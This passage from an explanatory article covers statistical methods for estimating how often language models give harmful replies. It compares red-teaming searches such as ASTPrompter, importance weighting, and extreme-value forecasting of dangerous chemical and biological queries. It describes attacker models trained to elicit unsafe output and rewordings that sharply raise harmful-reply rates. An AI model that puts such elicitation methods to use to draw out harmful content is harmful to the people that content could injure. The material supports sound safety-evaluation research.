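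That difference could be hard to detect. If one copy gives harmful replies to 2% of the test messages and the other to 1%, the tester needs about 2,300 messages per copy for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. If the rates are 0.02% and 0.01%, the tester needs about 235,000 per copy. Using messages that had already caused problems for the original model would reduce the number needed, but the results would no longer represent ordinary use.

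## Can a search for likely failures tell us how often a model will fail in use?

A success rate from a search describes the prompts that the search chose, which aren't the ones users send. When Hardy and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B, 39.0% of its replies were unsafe when ASTPrompter wrote the prompts, compared with 2.6% when an untuned copy of Llama wrote them. ASTPrompter had been trained to write prompts that draw unsafe replies, so the higher rate depends on the attacker as much as on the target.

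Let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes the prompt x. As before, u(x) is the chance that a user's message is x, and h(x) is the chance of a harmful reply. The search's success rate is

S = Σ π(x) h(x)

while the failure rate in use, which is the expected-harm sum for a single message, is

F = Σ u(x) h(x)

A perplexity term keeps the attacker's prompts probable, but it doesn't make S equal to F, as the earlier example of 1,000 equally probable continuations showed.

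### Correcting for the search

Multiplying and dividing each term of F by π(x) gives

F = Σ π(x) × [u(x) / π(x)] × h(x)

A tester can therefore use the attacker's prompts to estimate the failure rate in use, by counting each harmful reply u(x)/π(x) times instead of once. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and the ratio is the importance weight. In the following invented example, the attacker writes 1,000 prompts of three kinds. Within each kind, the attacker's prompts are like those of users.

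| Kind of message | Share of users' messages | Share of attacker's prompts | Chance of a harmful reply | Weight | Harmful replies expected | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 98.9% | 5% | 0.01% | 19.78 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Heated argument | 1% | 25% | 2% | 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Abuse | 0.1% | 70% | 40% | 0.0014 | 280 | 0.40 |

The attacker's success rate is 28.5%. The weighted counts add up to 0.70 per 1,000 prompts, so users would see a failure rate of 0.07%. The uncorrected 28.5% is about 400 times too high.

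The correction requires the user distribution, which nobody knows exactly. A tester who substitutes the scoring model's probabilities gets the failure rate for text that the scoring model would write. Alternatively, the classifier method described earlier could estimate u(x)/π(x) directly, using the attacker's prompts in place of the scoring model's text.

The correction also needs overlap, meaning that the attacker must have a reasonable chance of writing every kind of prompt that causes failures in use. Ordinary questions cause 14% of the harm in the example, but the attacker seldom asks them. In about 199 of every 200 runs, no ordinary question draws a harmful reply, and the estimate is near 0.06%. In the other run, a single harmful reply counts 19.78 times and raises the estimate to about 2%, nearly 30 times the true rate. The average over many runs is correct, but a tester who does only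 one run will probably get an estimate that is slightly too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples such an estimate needs. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the number for a rare failure is roughly

n ≈ exp[KL(u_fail ‖ π)]

where u_fail is the distribution of the users' messages that fail. The number grows very quickly with length. If the two distributions differ by an average of 0.5 per token, twenty-token prompts need about 22,000 samples, while messages of 296 tokens, the average in WildChat, need about 10⁶⁴.

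Overlap is a particular problem for attackers that repeat themselves. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes this objection to searches for individual failures, including adaptive stress testing, which tend to converge on one failure and miss the others. Perez and colleagues' attacker asked about invisibility in 78% of its questions, so it would be a poor basis for estimating how often a chatbot offends people who ask about other topics.

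One safeguard is to take half of the prompts from real messages and half from the attacker. Each prompt's weight is then u(x) / [½u(x) + ½π(x)], which can't exceed 2. In the example, a harmful reply to an ordinary question would raise the estimate by 0.19 percentage points instead of 2. The tester still benefits from the search, because the attacker's half contains many more failures than a random sample would.

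### Estimating very small probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance weighting in a setting simple enough to check. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight exactly defined input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words drawn according to their frequency. The rare event was a model choosing one particular target token as its top prediction for the next token.

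To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution, then picked targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The methods under test could run the model only 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce even the most common of these targets less than once on average.

They compared four methods:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes input tokens more probable if they tend to raise the target token's score, treating each position separately.
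- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete inputs and favours those that give the target a high score. It chooses its steps with a version of Zou and colleagues' optimiser.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones.
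- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses its tail as the estimate.

Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD. QLD did better than GLD, which was barely better than guessing the same number for every target. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

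MHIS samples inputs in proportion to p(x) × exp(score/T), where T is a constant, which is the same form as the ideal attacker's distribution under a KL penalty. For that attacker, the weight p_ref(x)/π\*(x) equals Z × exp(−r(x)/β), so the prompts with the highest harm scores get the least weight. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator if the tester can compute such ratios. The tester can do this for an attacker model that assigns a probability to every prompt, but it is difficult for an optimiser that only returns the best string it found.

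Their ranking depends partly on how they scored the methods. Many estimates were exactly zero, which their error measure couldn't handle, so they adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not have those probabilities in practice. When they tested the methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment, ITGIS and MHIS often found no input that produced the rarest targets, and so returned zero. In a safety test, this is the most dangerous error, because testers could take it to mean that the model never fails. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. It did better than Parulekar and Liu's own method when they penalised underestimates heavily, and mostly worse when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally.

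The probability of a failure can be easy to estimate even when a search fails to find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

These experiments were very different from chatbot use. Each input token was drawn independently, so even the "English" inputs were strings of unrelated words. The model produced only a single token, chosen without randomness. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the input distribution, which would bring the method closer to real prompts, but they didn't test this.

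### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took a random sample of prompts and extrapolated from the worst ones. (Erik Jones, the first author, also led the 2023 search for toxic prompts described earlier.) They begin by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is h(x) for the behaviour of interest. They then convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log h), which rises with h. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with records and rare extremes, suggests that for the most dangerous prompts

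log(1/n) ≈ aψ(n) + b

where ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the sample, then extend the line to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an h above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an h above one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log h falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line continues, −log h falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then cause harm about once in 460 replies, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

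To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing. For most of the tests, they measured the probability that a model would reply with one specific harmful sentence. This is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

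The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a developer would not know which ones were very far off.

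The highest elicitation probability isn't a failure rate. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply to n prompts:

1 − (1 − h(x₁)) × (1 − h(x₂)) × … × (1 − h(xₙ))

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is above 99%. Forecasts of this chance from samples of 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

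The method assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive later, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when it doesn't. Their dangerous queries came from a model instructed to write attacks, so those forecasts apply to similar attacks, not to ordinary users' prompts. A low-perplexity search can't supply the sample either, because its ten highest scores would depend on how strongly the search optimized for high scores.

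### Rare prompts and rare replies

A failure can be rare because the prompt is unusual, like a gibberish trigger, or because the model rarely gives the harmful reply. If users send a prompt once in 10⁶ messages and the model fails on it once in 10⁴ replies, that prompt adds 10⁻¹⁰ to F, the same amount as a prompt that users send once in 10¹⁰ messages and that always causes a failure.

A perplexity term accounts only for how rare the prompt is. The search can reward a prompt only if at least one of the sampled replies is a failure. If it samples five replies to a prompt that fails once in 10⁴ times, the chance that the sample includes a failure is about 0.05%. The prompt will almost always get a harm score near zero, so the search will favor prompts that fail more often, even if users send them much less.

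The original form of adaptive stress testing doesn't separate the two in this way. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat disturbances as the only thing that can change the outcome of a simulation. By that standard, the random choices a language model makes as it writes a reply are disturbances too. A search faithful to the original form would reward log p_ref(x) + log p(y | x), where x is the attacker's text and y is the harmful reply. ASTPrompter's perplexity term covers only x.

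Rare replies explain the jump from 1.6% to 74.0% when Angell and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly, as described earlier. The prompts stayed the same, so their perplexity couldn't explain the jump. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but on more requests after 1,000 samples per request.

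To avoid drawing 10,000 samples for each request, they applied importance weighting to the replies. They altered the target model's internal activations to make it refuse less often, then drew k replies, y₁ to y_k, from this unsafe version. If q is the unsafe version's distribution, the estimate is

h(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] × harm(yᵢ)

where harm(yᵢ) is 1 if a judge rates the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Unlike u(x), both probabilities in the ratio are known, because the tester can run both models. To keep enough overlap, Angell and colleagues blended the unsafe version with the original, or switched back to the original after the opening tokens.

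The method produced estimates that matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to get round the refusal. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous rewording. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such gaps, and 10,000 plain samples can't confirm a probability as small as 1 in 8 million. But in a separate check with 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B still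 gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the most dangerous rewordings. All the versions are in plain English, so a perplexity term would probably do little to pick out the dangerous ones.

They then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict how dangerous the worst of the remaining 70% would be, and the predictions were fairly accurate. However, they seem to have split the rewordings at random, so both groups would have contained versions of nearly every original request. Predicting the risk from entirely new requests would be harder.

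Newer methods can estimate much smaller probabilities. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while limiting how far it moves from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value, on average. The sample count doesn't reflect the computation needed to train the copy, and some of the events were simple, such as whether certain tokens appeared. It is less clear how well the method would estimate the chance of a harmful answer from a current chatbot.

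Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often rare outputs occur without building a second model. They pause the original model partway through many replies, continue the most worrying ones several times, and reduce the weight of each copy to compensate. The estimate is correct on average however they choose which replies to continue, though a poor choice makes it less precise. Plain sampling might need about a million replies to reliably estimate a probability of one in 100,000.

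All three methods estimate h(x) for a fixed prompt. To estimate F, a tester would have to draw real messages from a log, estimate h(x) for each, and average the results. Angell and colleagues leave a realistic distribution of harmless user prompts to future work.

### What each kind of test can establish

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in safety testing, which correspond to three ways of testing a language model. Falsification is the search for any input that makes the system fail, and includes worst-case searches for attacks. Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the failing input with the highest probability, p(x), which is the aim of a low-perplexity search. Failure probability estimation computes the chance that the system will fail on an input drawn at random.

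| Test | What a failure establishes | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case search | An attacker could make the model fail in this way | This search found nothing with the resources it had |
| Likely-failure search | The model fails on a prompt that the scoring model finds probable | The search found no failure among the probable prompts it tried |
| Rate estimate from n random user messages | Users have already met this kind of failure, or could | The failure rate is probably below 3/n |

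By a standard statistical rule, if 3,000 random user messages produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million messages with no failures. No similar rule applies to a search, because its prompts aren't a random sample of what users send.

A likely failure sets a minimum for the failure rate, since F is at least u(x) h(x) for any prompt x. But the minimum is usually far too low to be useful. If users wrote exactly as the scoring model does, a twenty-token prompt with a perplexity of 20 would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Even if the model always failed on that prompt, we would know only that F is at least 10⁻²⁶. The real rate could be 1% if many similar prompts also caused failures, or close to zero if none did.

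*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability can accomplish all three tasks, because the tester finds failures along the way and can then pick out the most likely one. This doesn't hold for every estimator. QLD produces a probability without finding any failing inputs, so developers have no examples to use in fixing the model. Random sampling finds examples, but very few when failures are rare. A likely-failure search is better at finding failures, and developers can use those failures to decide which kinds of conversation to sample more heavily when they measure the rate.

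A rate estimate also applies only to the users sampled, so it doesn't account for new attacks that spread later. A worst-case search can find such attacks before they spread, but Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others by searching in the wrong place.
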